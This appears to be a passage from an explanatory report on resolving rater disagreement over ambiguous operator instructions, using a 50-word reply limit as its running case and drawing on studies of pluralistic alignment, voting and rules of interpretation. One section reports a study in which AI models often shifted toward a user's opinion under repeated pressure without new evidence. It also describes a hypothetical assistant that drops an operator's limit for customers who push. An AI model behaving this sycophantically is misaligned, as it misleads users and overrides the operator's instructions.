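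However an operator selects a reading, the developer has to check that the assistant follows it faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond strongly to a setting and still get it wrong. For example, an assistant that learns the limit is strict might cut every reply to ten words, which no operator asked for. They also recommend testing cases where the setting shouldn't matter. A customer who asks about opening hours should get the same short answer whether the operator chose the literal or the purposive reading.

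### Sampling the readings

Ordinary training tends to make models worse at sampling. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after the models' alignment training. They used a distance that is 0 when each answer has the same share in both groups. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and it also rose for nearly all the other models they tested. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* reports that current instruction tuning harms steering as well as sampling. As a remedy, it proposes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model to match many sources of answers, drawn from more than 40 datasets.

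Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to give each answer option the same probability as the share of people who chose it. One dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. For example, 53.8% of respondents called more spending on education a top priority for the government, and 34.0% called it important but not a top priority.

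On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance from the survey results fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability is misplaced and how far it would have to move along the answer scale. Using the best single temperature for the untrained model lowered the distance only to 0.17. Temperature can't change which answer the model gives the highest probability.

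The skill carried over to related topics. Jo trained the model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on the others, and the match improved in all but one pairing. The gains were largest between obviously related topics, such as the pandemic and trust in institutions.

Matching people's answers was harder when the model answered in its own words. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", to which 49 people out of 100 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, training reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's on unseen questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of those questions, the trained model still produced no answer that people had given.

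Training also had side effects that Jo couldn't predict. The survey training lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while the game-show training raised it. But after the game-show training, the model left about a third of its stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline. The side effects might be smaller in a larger model, but Jo tested only this one.

Replies to a customer are longer and more varied than anything in Jo's experiments, so the weaker game-show result is probably the better guide. Also, no one has surveyed what operators mean by their instructions. Jo's results suggest that a model might learn the shares for word limits and extend them to limits on bullet points. It is much less certain that the model would extend them to unrelated rules, such as a ban on discussing competitors.

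### When one operator meant one thing

Sampling the readings of an operator's instruction would have a more basic problem even if a model matched the shares perfectly. Researchers developed pluralistic modeling mainly for conflicts of value. If people disagree about whether a city should create more car-free streets, each side may have a legitimate view, and a model that always favored one side would be unfair to the other. But an operator who writes "Keep every reply under 50 words" usually means something particular, and a rater who reads it differently has misjudged what the operator wanted, even if the guess was reasonable.

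Suppose that 60% of operators mean their limits purposively, 40% mean them literally, and the assistant can't tell which is which. If it samples the readings in the same proportions, it gives the right one with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

An assistant that always gave the purposive reply would be right 60% of the time. With sampling, customers of the same operator may also get inconsistent replies. The developer could avoid that by sampling one reading for each operator and keeping to it, but the assistant would still choose correctly for only 52% of operators.

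Matching the overall shares doesn't guarantee that 52% of replies will be right. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match a population exactly while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose the assistant gave the purposive reply to all customers of literal operators and to a third of the customers of purposive operators. Then 60% of its replies would be purposive, as intended, but only 20% would be right.

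Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism "may not be desirable in controlled environments such as customer support", which is the setting of the 50-word limit.

The split among raters is still useful if the developer treats it as evidence about what the operator probably meant. The assistant can then choose the reply with the best expected result. With the earlier ratings, that reply is the hedge, just as it was under averaging, but the average now reflects uncertainty about what one operator meant. This works only if raters split between the readings in roughly the same proportions as operators do, and nobody has checked that.

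The best reply to the objection is that a developer trains one model for many operators, who use the same words with different aims. One company asks for short replies because its chat window cuts off long messages, while another asks for them because it dislikes waffle. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this when they say that people vary in their "goals, intentions, and values" even within a single prompt. Weller and Barkett argue that differences between organizations deserve as much attention as differences between individuals, and the court and the bank in their study wanted different things from a decision-maker.

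This reply works as a defense of steering, which gives each operator the reading that operator meant, but not of sampling, which treats every operator as a random member of the population. Covering is still useful as a fallback when the assistant doesn't know the operator's aim, particularly if it can fit both readings into a short response.

Some operators won't have had any intention about the disputed case, so there may be no fact about what the limit meant for it. They could still decide if someone asked, and their decision would guide the assistant better than any distribution of raters' guesses.

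### Judging pluralism over a conversation

The three forms describe a model's possible replies to a single prompt. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this is the wrong thing to judge, because a model can express a wide range of views across all its users and still agree with whatever each one says. They would judge a model by whether it keeps disagreement visible during a conversation, and whether it changes its position for good reasons or just because the user insists. They count a model as acknowledging another view only if it names the view or cites the evidence for it, so a remark such as "it depends" isn't enough.

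They tested this with two-turn conversations on health, finance, work and other subjects. In each, the user asked for guidance while expressing a debatable opinion, then insisted on a stronger version without offering new evidence. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the replies.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
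| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The annotators had instructions to code unclear cases as giving in, which may inflate the last row. Vishwarupe and colleagues also combine their measures into a single score, which averages 0.21 for Claude, but this average doesn't seem to fit their formula. The formula gives zero to any second reply that doesn't mark its view as partial. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies marked their view as partial, which should keep the average at or below 0.116. The simpler counts in the table are safer to rely on. Both models are also well behind current ones.

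The same pattern would undermine covering in the 50-word case. Suppose the assistant's first reply to every customer covers both readings by giving the first step and offering the rest. If one customer demands the whole procedure at once and gets 300 words, while another politely accepts one step at a time, the operator's limit ends up applying only to customers who don't push.

A customer could also give a good reason for an exception. For example, if the device is a router, the reset may cut off the internet connection, so the customer needs all nine steps before starting. Unlike a repeated demand for the steps, this is new information about what the operator would want, so the assistant has grounds to change its reading.

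The readings can also be easier to reconcile over a whole conversation, because a model can stay within the limit and still give the full procedure by sending the steps one message at a time.

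## The case for fixing the reading before ratings are combined

Pluralistic modeling keeps both readings of the 50-word limit available to the assistant. A developer could instead choose between them before anyone rates a response, by writing a rule of interpretation, such as "Treat a numerical limit as strict unless the operator's other instructions suggest otherwise", and asking every rater to apply it.

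Raters who followed this rule would all reject the 300-word reply. They might still disagree about whether the fragment or the hedge serves the customer better, but they would be applying the same standard, so it makes sense to combine their votes. Under a rule that favored purpose, they would all accept the 300-word reply and could compare it with other complete answers. In either case, raters only have to apply the rule, even if they disagree with it.

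### What raters are there to do

Developers seldom explain why a rater's judgment should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. If they get one wrong by the developer's lights, the developer can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out, either a fact about the world or what a community believes or prefers.
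- **Authority.** Raters have a say of their own because they represent the public, rather like a small legislature.

Applied to the 50-word limit, these lead to different questions, different raters and different ways of handling a 60/40 split:

| Role of the raters | Question they answer | Who should rate | What to do with a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What does the developer's policy on length limits require? | People who apply the policy as its writers would | Check the policy, and treat verdicts that contradict it as errors |
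| Evidence about one operator | What did this operator mean? | People who know how businesses write instructions | Follow the majority, if raters are right more often than not |
| Evidence about operators in general | What do operators usually mean by such a limit? | A representative sample of operators | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | How should assistants treat such limits? | A random sample of the public | Use a procedure that the losing side can accept as fair |

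Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies and the extension model for style, where a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A random sample of the public has little claim to decide how one shop's word limit applies to its support page, so the authority model seems the weakest fit here.

Extension and evidence usually conflict, because a rater can't track both the developer's opinion and an independent fact. Coyne allows one exception, when the developer's own preference is to track that fact. The exception fits operator instructions well, since Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to work out what the operator intended. So a rater who extends the developer's judgment must look for evidence of that intent. Developers should therefore choose raters who are good at telling what operators mean, even if those raters often disagree with the developer's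 staff.

Unclear instructions can by themselves make raters disagree. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is the extension model, but part of their guidance told raters only to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take that as a request to apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, in which raters answer different questions and the developer combines their answers as if they had all answered the same one.

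Coyne proposes dividing rating into separate tasks, each with suitable raters and its own way of combining their judgments. For operator instructions, one group could decide what an instruction requires, and another could compare the responses that meet that requirement.

### When a majority finds the operator's meaning

If the operator meant something definite, the raters' verdicts are evidence of what the operator meant, and counting votes can be a good way to find it. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for this. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and larger groups do better still.

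Suppose five raters judge whether the operator meant the limit strictly, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. But if a shared bias makes each rater right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes it less accurate. With 101 raters, the majority is right about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each rater is right 60% of the time.

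A shared bias is quite likely. In the rule experiments, about 62% of people sided with the wording when someone broke a rule's text but not its purpose. If raters split the same way over the word limit, a majority vote of five would be right 72% of the time when the operator meant the limit strictly and 28% of the time when the operator didn't, and the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the votes.

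Raters have an easier job when the reading is fixed. If each applies it correctly 90% of the time, a majority of five does so 99% of the time. But if that reading fits 60% of operators, only about 60% of the labels will match what the operator meant. If five independent raters instead used the context to judge what the operator meant, and each was right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 68% of the time.

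A blanket rule therefore ignores what raters could have learned from the particular case. A more useful rule would list the clues raters should use to choose a reading, such as whether the operator gave a reason for the limit or asked elsewhere for complete instructions.

### Ratings without a settled view behind them

Some ratings may not reflect a real preference, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

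Ghafouri and colleagues found both patterns in preference data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, one person gave the same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had said "Hello" and the model had offered to help. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming a judgment on the spot. These are their interpretations, based mostly on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about.

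Inconsistent raters can also change the majority label. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority label changed on 18.6% of prompts. They didn't test whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

Some of the raters in a 60/40 split over the word limit may have no view about it. If 20 of 100 raters chose at random and divided evenly, the other 80 must have split 50–30. Pooled labels and distributional reward models would keep the random votes along with the considered ones. A rule of interpretation would at least give undecided raters something to apply.

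Repeating questions wouldn't reveal who reads literally and who reads purposively, because both kinds of rater can be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They recommend that the developer fix the question if raters have understood it differently, whereas if raters hold different values, the developer might personalize the model.

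### Prescribing a reading or rewriting the rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested whether fixing the reading of a rule makes judges agree. They turned principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 56 rules, such as a requirement to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether AI responses in real conversations complied with each rule.

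The judges often disagreed when they had no guidance on how to read the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on equality and one on wanting only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they divide evenly:

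D = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With five judges and a yes-or-no question, a 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 vote 0.72 and a 3–2 vote 0.97.

They then told the judges how to read the rules, using 12 strategies borrowed from the interpretation of statutes. They modeled "narrow" on textualism and "broad" on purposivism, the legal counterparts of the literal and purposive readings. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, judges who weren't told how to read the rules had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

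Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly. This doesn't necessarily mean they followed the rules' purposes, because a rule's purpose can also narrow its scope, as with Fuller's war memorial. A judge told to read the 50-word limit "broadly" might apply it more strictly instead of excusing the long reply.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. He and colleagues had one model judge using each of the 12 strategies in turn, so the entropy measures how much the verdict depended on the strategy. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. They measured the results on 5,000 conversations they had set aside.

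| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
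| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first three replace a duty to do something with a ban. A strict judge might fail a soup recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe would pass the revised rule because it clearly doesn't promote torture. Some of the extra agreement may have come about because the revised rules require less of the response.

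An operator could make the word limit equally clear in two opposite ways:

- "Keep every reply under 50 words, even if you have to send instructions one step at a time."
- "Keep replies under 50 words, except when a customer needs instructions that don't fit."

Either version should bring disagreement over the 300-word reply close to zero. Entropy can show that the original needs clarifying, but not which version the operator wants.

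### Finding the instructions that need a rule

A developer can't write a separate rule for every instruction, so it needs to find the ones that divide people. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score called DELTA for this. Raters decide whether a policy permits or prohibits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share x of the verdicts says that the policy permits a case, the score for that case is

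4 × x × (1 − x)

A 60/40 split scores 0.96, almost as high as an even split, which scores 1. A 90/10 split scores 0.36. The formula also gives 1 if every rater is completely undecided, but Dong and colleagues show how to separate individual indecision from disagreement between raters. A split between literal and purposive readings would show up in the disagreement component.

The policy's overall score is the average over its cases, so it depends heavily on which cases the developer includes. Suppose a developer tests the word limit on 20 customer questions, and raters disagree only about the nine-step reset. The limit then scores 0.96 / 20, or about 0.05, and looks clear. If all 20 questions needed long answers and divided raters the same way, it would score 0.96. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the scores as useful only for comparing policies on the same cases with the same raters.

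Asking people about every case is expensive, so the researchers also built a version in which language models write the cases and play the raters. To check it, they had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real campus disputes, with 30 raters per policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which is high enough to suggest which instructions to examine first but too low to replace asking people. Directly asking a language model to rate each policy's ambiguity worked much less well.

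More reasoning may not improve the simulated raters. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared conventional models with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers. The models predicted how people would divide over hate speech, emotions in posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Letting them reason for longer made no significant difference on these items.

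Ni and colleagues suggest that training reasoning models on single correct answers may leave them poorly suited to questions with several defensible answers. The reasoning models they tested were from the DeepSeek-R1 series, released in early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Conventional models improved when prompted to think step by step, so the training seems to be more of a problem than reasoning itself. Models predicted how people would split far better when asked directly what share would choose each answer than when the researchers sampled ten answers and counted them.

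### A written rule and the judge who applies it

Writing down a reading doesn't settle every case, because someone still has to apply it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models study people's choices between responses and write principles to explain them. They then used each list to predict further choices in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the response favored by more principles won.

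The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, agreement rose to 78%. They conclude that a list of principles "is not yet an executable decision rule", because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict.

The 50-word case has this problem if the list contains "obey length limits" and "give complete instructions". Counting gives a 1–1 tie between the literal and purposive replies. Adding a third principle, such as "be friendly", might break the tie for a reason unrelated to the operator's intentions. The developer needs to specify which principle takes priority and when.

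Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favored the same response about 73% of the time. But a single model judging the same items twice gave the same judgment only about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models came from inconsistency within each model.

Lawyers face a similar problem because the traditional rules for reading statutes, called canons, often conflict, but that doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports an experiment in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people interpreted the disputed words in 180 cases where a judge had followed one canon over another. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on the reading that one of the canons supported, and the courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. A developer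 could test its own rules of interpretation on ordinary readers in the same way, although agreement among readers wouldn't prove what an operator meant.

### When consistent raters are wrong about the operator

The main objection to fixing the reading is that raters can apply a rule consistently and still be wrong about what the operator wants. If the developer instructs raters to treat every limit as strict, they will reject the 300-word reply even for operators who would have wanted it, and their high agreement will make the labels look reliable. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result matches the rulemaker's intent. In *At the boundary*, their introduction to the journal feature that includes the study, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) also ask how to refine rules without settling for consistency alone.

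Majority voting can lead to the same mistake, as the 28% figure shows, but it gives operators no rule to read. The case for a stated rule is that people can inspect and correct it. An operator who learns that the assistant treats numerical limits as strict can add an exception for instructions. If many operators add the same exception, the developer can change the default and have raters judge the affected examples again. With conflicting votes, the developer would first have to discover that raters had read the instruction differently, which is hard to tell from reward models' scores.

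This combines a default with steering. It also partly answers the objection about wasted information, since the operator knows more about the limit than any rater does. But it only works if operators see the rule and notice when it produces bad responses. An operator who never reads the assistant's conversations may not find out that customers are getting three steps out of nine.

Publishing the rule's text wouldn't be enough either, because the results in Clifford and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the method of applying it. Operators would also need worked examples of what the assistant does under the rule, including hard cases like the reset.

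The developer could check the rule before training by asking a few hundred operators which reply they would want in cases like this one. If 80% chose the purposive reply, that would be a sensible default, and the other 20% would need an easy way to change it. If they split evenly, any default would be wrong for about half of them, so it would be better to ask each operator when they first write the limit.
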